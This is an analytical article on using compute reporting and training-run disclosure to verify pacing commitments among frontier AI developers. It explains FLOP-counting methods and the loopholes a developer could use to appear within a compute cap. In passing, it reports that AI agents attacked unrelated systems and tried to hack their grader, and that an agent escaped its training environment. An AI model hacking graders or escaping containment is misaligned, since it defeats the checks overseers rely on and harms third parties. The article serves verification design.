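# Compute reporting and training-run disclosure for verifying commitments among frontier AI developers

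## What developers promise each other, and how a promise can be checked

In compute reporting, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) state how much computing power they have used and what they used it for. Training-run disclosure covers when a single job of building or changing a model began, how large it was, and what data and code went into it. Both have mattered more since September 2026, when the heads of leading developers began to talk openly about slowing down. Some have since made limited promises. Such a promise is of little use to a rival that cannot check whether it is being kept, and figures on computing power are one possible way to check.

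### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The weights start out random, and developers make them useful in two main stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. A training program compares the prediction with the real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, the model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it is not yet good at completing tasks. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as writing software, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour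 more likely. Developers often call everything after pretraining "post-training". Pretraining and RL can proceed independently, so a company can hold back the pretraining of its next model while it keeps improving its current one with RL.

A training run is one continuous job, or a linked series of jobs, that produces or changes a model's weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand such chips working together at full speed would need between eleven and twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

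### The promises of autumn 2026

The current round began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring them. Under the pacing he proposed, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

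The plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, whom Amodei called the key to the "verifiability" of any pacing commitment. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though he noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as possible. In September, Anthropic committed only to the first step, which gives outside evaluators access but does not require the company to train less.

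Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, both responded favourably. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards, and he too said that pacing does not mean stopping. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Anthropic's lead is relevant to verification as well as to motive, because a slowdown that everyone follows tends to preserve the leader's position, which gives the companies behind more reason to ask for proof.

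On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models undertake to set up four layers of control:

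1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and sees that the company acts on them.

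The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement, though its text allows that governments might one day turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and that Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only "a start". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members. As Mascellino describes it, the accord has no term on computing power, so a signatory could double the size of its training runs or start a new one without breaking any of the four undertakings or having to tell the others.

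In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He again rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, explains that the speed limit would require a developer to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Under the pacing principle, government would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds, based on capability rather than training compute, without matching gains in safety and security.

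The proposals came with a list of steps Anthropic says it is taking voluntarily. Embedded evaluators have already begun work, the company has made its model weights harder to steal, and dozens of technical staff, mostly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams (inference is the running of finished models), have moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan reports that more than 100 further employees, including several senior leaders, are moving out of the teams that build models. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that Anthropic is replacing third-party parts of its software with its own code. As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO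 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants the law to impose a wait four to six times as long.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve the security around the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied in January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The two pauses are easy to confuse, but they mean very different things to a rival, because a developer can withhold a finished model from customers while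 training its successor at full speed.

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman, its chief executive and president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They favour perplexity as the metric, which measures how badly a model predicts text (its logarithm is the pretraining loss). OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed it as a shared metric the week before, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

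OpenAI also says that in September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its closed training environment. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Without those details, rivals have no defined commitment to hold OpenAI to.

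### Declaration and verification

A declaration is a figure or fact that a party states about itself before anyone has checked it. Verifying it means checking it against evidence the party does not fully control. A declaration can be long and detailed and still be unverified. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

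The delayed pretraining run shows the gap between the two. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the relevant paragraph in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reader with the username Archimedes asked how anyone could know that the delay was more than "safety-washing", and suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some new models and would have used the six weeks and the chips for post-training anyway.

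This doubt is harder to settle than a suspicion of lying. If Anthropic were secretly pretraining in December, its statement would be false, and records of what its chips were doing could expose it. In Archimedes's scenario, the whole statement is true but nothing has slowed down. To rule that out, an outsider would need to know when the run would have started without any safety concern, and the plan that would show this is an internal document.

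Other readers gave reasons to believe Anthropic. One thought an employee would blow the whistle on a sham. Another argued that the company would not give up trust for a small gain unless superintelligence were only months off. A third pointed to the sacrifices that accompanied the delay, above all moving researchers off capabilities work. These reasons are sensible, but the second fails when superintelligence is close, which is when a rival would most want assurance, and the third relies largely on transfers that Anthropic itself reported.

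A developer can provide stronger evidence by letting an outside group make its own assessment. ABC News reports that Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff, and that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Why each developer needs evidence about the others

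Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, and one of them values the possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This developer slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **This developer races** | 3 | 2 |

The best result for each developer is that both slow down, because both then have time to make their models safe. The worst is to slow down alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both slowing and both racing, because each developer does best by matching its rival. If the rival slows, the payoff is 4 for slowing and 3 for racing, and if the rival races, it is 2 for racing and 0 for slowing.

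The developer's choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to the rival slowing. Slowing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing is the better choice only when *p* is greater than 2/3. Two developers who each think the other is 50% likely to slow will both race, though both would prefer that both slowed. Evidence that the rival is slowing helps by raising *p*. If being left behind is worse than in the table, say −4 instead of 0, the developer must be more than 6/7 sure and so needs better evidence.

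If the 3 were a 5, racing past a rival who has slowed would be the most attractive outcome, and no value of *p* would make slowing worthwhile. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which the players need penalties as well as information.

Determining which of the two games frontier developers are in requires some guessing about their motives. Their public statements fit the first. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary so that cautious developers do not fall behind, and Amodei asks for limits on everyone, including his own company, but refuses to stop alone. A reader of StanislavKrym's post used hypothetical numbers to explain that refusal: if a company thinks there is an 80% chance of things going well if it gets there first, and a 60% chance if anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. But a company that planned to race ahead of a trusting rival would make the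 same public statements, which is another reason to want evidence from sources other than the companies' essays.

Both companies did slow a little without any such assurance, so they can evidently tolerate a short delay, though how much it sets them back is unclear. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Investors seem not to have minded, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but one day's trading is weak evidence of who will have the better model in the spring. If a lead is only a few months long, as Amodei's figures suggest, an annual report would reach a rival after the race had been decided.

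Amodei has another answer to the problem, the "Race to the Top". He argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose the company because of it and tell the firms they turned down, which then take an interest in copying it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the recruiting effect is real but objects that a company racing at the front also draws others into racing for superintelligence. Reputation is also a limited incentive because people can reward a company only for what they can see. Recruits can see that a company has let evaluators in, but they can't see whether it has kept a training run below some size unless somebody reports it.

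### Three sample promises

No commitment made so far sets a limit on computing power that a rival could test. The following three illustrative commitments do, though they are simpler than anything a real agreement would contain. They will serve as test cases for each kind of evidence.

- **Promise A:** no training run above 2×10^26 FLOP before a set date.
- **Promise B:** no more than 30% of computing power on making models more capable.
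- **Promise C:** no new pretraining run begins before a set date.

Checking A requires knowing the number of operations in the developer's largest run. That takes a complete list of runs, since a cheating developer would leave off the one that breaks the promise. It also takes a rule for where one run ends and another begins. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5×10^26 FLOP, then trains the same weights further a month later with another 1×10^26. Each run complies if they are counted separately, but as one linked series they total 2.5×10^26 and break the promise. Checkers also have little time, because the hundred thousand chips in the earlier example could reach the limit in a little over three weeks at full speed.

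Promise B concerns a fraction, so the checker needs to know both how much computing power the company used in a given period and how much of it went into capabilities work. The checker can find the first total by counting chips and hours, but the second requires sorting every job by purpose, and many jobs have more than one. An RL run that teaches a model to write better code and also to follow instructions more faithfully could be classed as capabilities work or as something else. The promise also doesn't limit absolute amounts, since 30% of a fleet that has doubled is as much computing power as 60% of the old one. Full information about A would not be enough to check B, because a company could keep every run small and still use nine-tenths of its chips for capabilities work.

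Promise C requires only the start date of every pretraining run, so a checker has to establish that no run was hidden. The promise looks the easiest of the three because it requires no count of operations, but a single hidden run would break it, and records of any number of honest runs do not prove that there was no other. The parties would also need to settle whether a small test run counts, and whether further pretraining of an old model is "new". Of the three promises, this is the closest to what Anthropic says it is doing until January. It also has the weakness that Archimedes noticed, which is that a company that had finished pretraining the week before could keep the promise while using its chips around the clock for reinforcement learning.

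## How the computation in a training run is counted

To test promise A, which sets a limit of 2×10^26 FLOP, a checker has to calculate how much computation a run used, because no meter on the machines shows it. One standard method starts from the size of the model and its training data, and the other starts from the chips and how long they ran. The two results usually agree to within a factor of two. Decisions about which operations to count toward a model cause larger differences, and can put the same model above or below the limit.

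### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer first makes a forward pass, running the text through the model to get a prediction. Each parameter, or weight, is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2*N* operations per token for a model with *N* parameters.

The computer then makes a backward pass to find out how each weight should change. This involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how much each weight contributed to the error, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer of the model, where the procedure repeats. Together they take about 4*N* operations. The full cost per token is therefore 6*N*, and for *D* training tokens:

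training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Meta has disclosed that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP. This leaves out some smaller operations, mainly in the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it and needs more computation per token as texts get longer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, includes these operations in a detailed calculation and gets 4.06×10^25 FLOP, only about 6% more.

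The match is close partly because Llama's training texts were mostly of moderate length, around 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula for training mainly on texts longer than 100,000 tokens. RL on long software tasks can produce texts of that length, so the simple formula may undercount the computation it uses.

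A developer chooses *N* and *D* before a run begins, so it can use this method in advance. Rivals often can't use it even after the run, because both numbers may be trade secrets.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second listed in the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach. For language models it is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips often wait for data or for an earlier step to finish.

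Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second. If utilisation was 40% (an assumed figure), the cluster performed about 6.6×10^18 FLOP per second and needed 67 days to reach 3.8×10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knew the chips and the 67 days but not the utilisation could only narrow the total to between 1.9×10^25 and 5.7×10^25 FLOP, assuming utilisation between 20% and 60%.

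Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators combine them, but the main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product) and the annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the two figures differ. Suppose the model method gives 1.45×10^26 for some run and the hardware method gives 2.9×10^26. The run breaks promise A if regulators use the geometric mean, 2.05×10^26, but not if they use the harmonic mean, 1.93×10^26. A checker learns more from the twofold gap between the estimates than from either average, because the gap may mean that the developer has left something out.

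The cross-check can also be circular. Engineers commonly measure utilisation by timing how many tokens per second the cluster processes, multiplying by the 6*N* operations each token needs, and dividing by the cluster's peak speed. The hardware formula then multiplies that fraction by the peak speed and the running time, which gives 6 × *N* × *D* again. If the developer has understated *N*, both methods give the same wrong answer. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as logs of chip activity.

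Sources disagree on which method to prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, accepts both in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute but calls the model formula more precise and often preferable. Its members have the inputs to that formula. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about how a company builds its models. But it gives only a single total, so applying a rule that treats some techniques differently requires the model method, unless the developer runs each technique on its own chips.

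Hardware figures can also be useful to someone who knows nothing about the jobs. A cloud provider can estimate how much computation a customer used in total, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that this total is an upper bound on any single job. If a company has used 10^26 FLOP in total since promise A took effect, counting every provider and its own machines, no run it began after that date can have broken the promise. The bound soon stops helping for the largest developers, because a hundred thousand chips like Meta's, at 40% utilisation, pass 2×10^26 FLOP in about 58 days, whether they are used for one run or a thousand.

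### One model and five totals

In a hypothetical case, a developer pretrains a model with 200 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token) on 50 trillion tokens. During RL, the model generates 40 trillion tokens of attempts at tasks, and the training program updates the weights on 10 trillion of them. Of the pretraining tokens, 10 trillion are synthetic data written by another AI model, the teacher, which has a trillion active parameters and was itself pretrained on 50 trillion tokens. Generating text requires only forward passes, so it takes 2*N* operations per token instead of 6*N*.

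| Computation | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 200 billion × 50 trillion | 6×10^25 | 6×10^25 |
| RL updates | 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion | 1.2×10^25 | 7.2×10^25 |
| Generating RL attempts | 2 × 200 billion × 40 trillion | 1.6×10^25 | 8.8×10^25 |
| Teacher writes synthetic data | 2 × 1 trillion × 10 trillion | 2×10^25 | 1.08×10^26 |
| Teacher's own pretraining | 6 × 1 trillion × 50 trillion | 3×10^26 | 4.08×10^26 |

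A developer could truthfully publish any figure in the last column. The lowest is less than a third of promise A's limit, and the highest is about twice that limit.

If the developer trained the teacher after making promise A, the teacher's run broke the promise regardless of how the smaller model is counted. The counting rule matters when the teacher is older than the promise or belongs to someone else. A company that expected a limit on training runs could therefore train one very large teacher beforehand and use it to improve smaller models for as long as the limit lasted.

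### Number formats, mixtures of experts and recomputation

Chips can work with numbers of different precision, and most perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation equally whatever its number format, and Erben and colleagues agree. They argue that precision makes little difference to the finished model when the number of operations is the same. However, the comparison they describe is between 32-bit and 16-bit training, so it supports the rule less firmly for 8-bit training.

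Under this rule, the invented model's pretraining counts as 6×10^25 FLOP whether it was done in 8-bit or 16-bit format. The hardware method gives the right total only if the peak speed used matches the format. If the developer trained in 8-bit and a rival assumes 16-bit, the rival will calculate 3×10^25 FLOP, half the correct total.

In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed to Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released this year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including RL. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, had earlier guessed that some of them, the Opus 4 models, took about 3×10^26 operations in 8-bit. Nesov's revised guess was that Anthropic had trained them in 16-bit, on about half as much hardware as in the earlier estimate. The revision cut the implied number of operations by at least two-thirds but the implied hardware by only half. These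 are an outsider's guesses and weak evidence of what Anthropic did, but they show that operations and hardware are only loosely related when nobody states the number format. Converting between formats is not always a matter of doubling or halving either, since Nesov puts the speed advantage of 8-bit on Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times.

A limit also affects which number format a developer chooses. A developer short of chips has a reason to train in 8-bit, which gets more operations from the same machines. If promise A were a tighter constraint than chip supply, the developer might go back to 16-bit, using twice as many chip-hours to get a slightly better model with the same official count.

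Counting all operations equally becomes harder when a model barely uses multiplication. In the BitNet design, most weights need only about one bit, so simple additions can replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model, which would reduce the invented model's pretraining count from 6×10^25 FLOP to 1.6×10^24. However, they derive the 0.16 from energy measurements. The count would be far higher under the Forum's rule, which treats every numerical operation the same, however little energy it uses.

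Mixture-of-experts models cause less disagreement. These models consist partly of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, since the others are not used in processing that token. If the invented model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, a rival who knows only its full size will estimate pretraining at 4.8×10^26 operations, eight times too high, and accuse an honest developer of breaking promise A.

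The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again when needed, which is called recomputation. The Forum doesn't count these repeated operations because they don't improve the model. If a developer recomputed everything, each token would need one more forward pass, or 8*N* operations instead of 6*N*. The invented model's pretraining would then take 8×10^25 FLOP on the chips but still count as 6×10^25. A checker working from the chips' activity logs would find a third more computation than the developer declared, and would have to know how much the developer recomputed to tell this from hidden training.

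### Reinforcement learning and reward models

In RL, generating attempts can take more computation than learning from them. An early and extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move in these games took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so a rule that counted only the training would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

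The study's general rule counts any computation that updates the final model's weights, and any that produces training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's moves meet the second condition, as do a language model's attempts at RL tasks. But the study excludes outputs that never enter a weight update, which make up three-quarters of the attempts in the hypothetical model. The 4×10^24 FLOP used to generate the 10 trillion tokens that the training program used would count, but the 1.2×10^25 FLOP used to generate the other 30 trillion would not. This lowers the total from 8.8×10^25 to 7.6×10^25 FLOP.

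The unused attempts probably do contribute to training. A training program often compares an attempt's score with the average for other attempts at the same task, so an attempt can influence an update even if the program never trains on its text. Developers also have to generate many attempts to find the ones worth keeping. Counting every attempt would be simpler and harder to manipulate. The Frontier Model Forum has no rule on this, so its members could either count the unused attempts or leave them out.

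Generation also distorts hardware estimates. Utilisation is usually lower than in training because a model produces tokens one after another, which tends to leave chips idle while data is read from memory. Suppose the invented developer reaches 40% utilisation in pretraining and RL updates but only 10% when generating. Generation then accounts for 18% of the operations but 47% of the chip time. An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation throughout would calculate 1.36×10^26 FLOP for a model that used 8.8×10^25 FLOP.

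These rules used to matter little because RL and other post-training used little computation. Erben and colleagues estimate that one post-training stage for Llama's 405-billion-parameter model took about 1% as much computation as its pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, they put the post-training share at about 20%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of AI models, wrote *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* jointly with Google DeepMind's policy writers. In it, Epoch AI estimates that computation for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while computation for pretraining was growing four- to fivefold a year. Growth that fast would soon exhaust the available chips, but even a short period of it would be enough for RL to use more computation than pretraining.

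RL may also use a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts. Epoch AI says that existing rules don't count any of the computation used to build one, although developers may generate millions of answers to do so. Erben and colleagues would count the operations a reward model performs when scoring attempts, but not those used to train it.

How serious this omission is depends on the training method. Erben and colleagues examined the stage of training in which Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, learns from pairs of better and worse answers. That stage, including the work of a frozen reference copy of the model, took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total, yet it raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The omission may be more serious for OpenAI's system that achieved a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical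 Olympiad. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited a strong reward model for that result, but nobody outside the company knows how much compute the reward model took.

### Teachers and synthetic data

A teacher model can help train a smaller model in two ways. It can generate text for the smaller model to train on, as in the invented case. In distillation, the teacher outputs a probability for every possible next token at each point in a text, and the smaller model learns to match these probabilities. They carry more information than the text alone. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the computation. More recently, Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

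Erben and colleagues exclude the computation used to generate synthetic text that other training runs could reuse. They argue that such text resembles text written by people, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which model, if any, had produced it. They acknowledge that the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model. For distillation, they count the operations the teacher model performs to produce its probabilities, but not its earlier training. If the teacher and student train together and each affects the other, they count the training of both.

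This distinction has odd consequences. In the invented case, the 2×10^25 FLOP the teacher uses to write text is not counted. If the teacher instead gave probabilities for all 50 trillion pretraining tokens, it would use 2 × 1 trillion × 50 trillion = 10^26 FLOP, all of which would count. A developer close to a limit would therefore have a reason to have the teacher write text instead of giving probabilities. The distinction rests on the idea that a teacher's probabilities are specific to one student, but a frozen teacher always gives the same probabilities for the same text, so a developer could store them and use them to train another model with the same vocabulary.

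Epoch AI argues that leaving out synthetic data omits a substantial amount of computation. Microsoft's phi-4 relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, and generating it with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% as much computation as pretraining. Developers now also use models to filter and improve data and to build practice environments for RL, which are even harder to fit into a count of training tokens. Yet Epoch AI's own published totals add up pretraining and post-training and leave out synthetic data, probably because outsiders can rarely find out how much of it there was.

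None of these organisations proposes a workable way to count the teacher's pretraining towards its students' totals. One teacher may help train ten models, and adding 3×10^26 FLOP to each would count the same run ten times. Dividing that figure among the students would make each one's total fall whenever the developer trained another student. Erben and colleagues add that it would be very hard to measure how much of a student's ability came from its teacher. Leaving out the teacher's pretraining is defensible for these reasons, but in the invented case it removes nearly three-quarters of the computation behind the model.

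### Older bases, combined models and abandoned runs

Developers often continue to pretrain an existing model instead of starting from random weights. As with promise A, this raises the question of whether linked runs count together. If the invented developer adds 20 trillion tokens every few months, at 2.4×10^25 FLOP each time, the cumulative total passes the limit at the fifth extension, reaching 2.08×10^26 FLOP. The approach of Erben and colleagues is cumulative, since each version builds on the weights of the one before. In the thread that backslashN began, Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both do continued pretraining. If so, whoever publishes a compute figure for their models needs to state whether it covers the whole history of the weights or only the latest addition.

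Models can also have several ancestors. A developer might train ten models with 10^25 FLOP each, join them into a mixture of experts, and train the result further. The Frontier Model Forum says to treat the product as one model "with all the resulting computation", which most naturally means 10^26 FLOP plus the joint training. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest ancestor, 10^25 FLOP, because joining models does not add their abilities together. They recognise that this could let a developer hide computation, and say regulators should reconsider if anyone exploits it. For promise A, the exception is too lenient. A developer could join five models of 1.9×10^26 FLOP each into one much larger model, which would count as 1.9×10^26 FLOP even though its parts took 9.5×10^26 to train. Erben and colleagues have a stricter rule for merging, in which a developer blends the weights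 of several models into one set. That rule counts a shared base once and adds all the separate training after it.

Failed runs and experiments are the least disputed exclusion. Both the Forum and Erben and colleagues leave out versions that a developer discards, because their weights are not part of the final model, even though the developer may have learned a lot from them. It is less clear how to count training that is lost when a run restarts from a saved copy. If the invented developer's pretraining goes wrong at 30 trillion tokens and the engineers restart from a copy saved at 20 trillion, the lost training used 1.2×10^25 FLOP. A count from the finished model omits this and gives 6×10^25 FLOP, while a count from the chips includes it and gives 7.2×10^25.

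This exclusion makes sense when measuring how much computation went into a given model, which is what both standards were designed to do. But promise A concerns the size of a run, so a developer that trained a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and then threw it away would have broken the promise. Under either standard, there would be no finished model to report that run against. Erben and colleagues go further and define their total by the "final deployed model", which would be awkward to apply while Anthropic is holding back the general release of its newest models. The exclusion would be even worse for promise B, because experiments are a large part of making models more capable.

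### Margins of error

The two standards also allow different amounts of imprecision. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if those techniques together make up less than 20% of the total, unless a regulator asks about them. They got 20% by rounding up the uncertainty that remains after averaging the two counting methods.

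In the invented model, generating RL attempts accounts for 18% of the 8.8×10^25 FLOP, so the developer could leave it untracked under one standard but not the other. Near a limit, this allowance can determine whether a run appears to comply. A run of 2.4×10^26 FLOP with 19% of its operations untracked would be reported as 1.94×10^26 and appear to keep promise A. Erben and colleagues argue that even a doubling matters little when legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. That is reasonable for a law that selects models for closer attention, where a mistake means some extra paperwork or a missed review. Rivals who have agreed on a cap will care about a 20% overrun, and they would need either a smaller allowance or a cap set low enough to leave room for such an overrun.

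Under another Forum rule, when several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer reports only the best one in each fixed period, such as six months. This does little harm to checking promise A, since one report is enough to reveal a breach. But someone checking promise B would not learn about the RL that went into the other variants. Six months is also longer than the lead that Amodei says US developers usually have over one another.

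Erben and colleagues based their guidance on the Forum's, so their many points of agreement aren't independent confirmation. The two differ only slightly on the invented model. Both count the 7.2×10^25 FLOP of pretraining and RL updates, and neither requires counting the 3×10^26 FLOP used for the teacher. They might differ on up to 1.6×10^25 FLOP used to generate attempts.

### Equal counts and unequal models

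One of the three issues in Epoch AI's article is computation outside ordinary pretraining and post-training, such as computation used for a teacher model or a reward model. The other two issues would remain even if every developer counted computation the same way.

Some operations improve a model much more than others. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, on the assumption that o1 was GPT-4o with additional reasoning training. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the computation used for the original pretraining. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI judges that the same amount of additional pretraining would have changed almost nothing. OpenAI has not confirmed the connection between the two models, and o1 also spent more computation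 on each answer, so not all of the gain came from training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because DeepSeek published the details. Reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much computation as the base model's pretraining raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

The hypothetical developer could therefore cut pretraining by 10 trillion tokens, use the freed 1.2×10^25 FLOP for RL updates, and report the same total for what might be a much more capable model. Keeping promise A would limit the size of the developer's runs but would not necessarily slow its progress.

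The remaining issue Epoch AI raises is that a model's abilities in use also depend on the tools and software around it, which don't add to training compute. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better on tests when it had tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model better at programming by giving it access to files and other software.

Epoch AI still suggests using compute figures to pick out models for closer examination, alongside direct tests of ability, because developers roughly fix the figures before training and auditors can check them afterwards. It also considers regulating whole organisations instead of single models. Counting compute by organisation would avoid many of the disputes about what counts towards a particular model. A company's total would include the compute used for abandoned runs, unused attempts and in-house synthetic data, whichever model they served. It would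 still omit the compute used by another company's teacher model, since that work takes place on someone else's chips.

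## Compute figures for individual models, from developers and from outside estimates

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train a particular leading model. Anthropic gave a partial figure on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by its co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The post was mainly about pretraining loss as a basis for limits, but Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan 2026).

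Promise A allows runs of up to 2×10^26 FLOP. Anthropic may have been able to make that promise in January without changing anything, but neither Kaplan's wording nor outside estimates are enough to establish this.

### What "most Claude models" leaves open

Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and Anthropic's chief architect, announced the figure on X the same day. It applies to most of "the Claude models we released this year", according to the wording Vladimir Nesov quoted in the thread backslashN started. McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes RL and other post-training, which added almost 50% to the invented model's pretraining total.

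Some readers took the statement to be stronger than it was. backslashN summarised it as a claim about Anthropic's frontier models, and Nesov replied that it was about released Claude models in general. Faisal (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had "long overestimated what the biggest models cost to train", but the statement allowed for exceptions, and the biggest models could all be among them.

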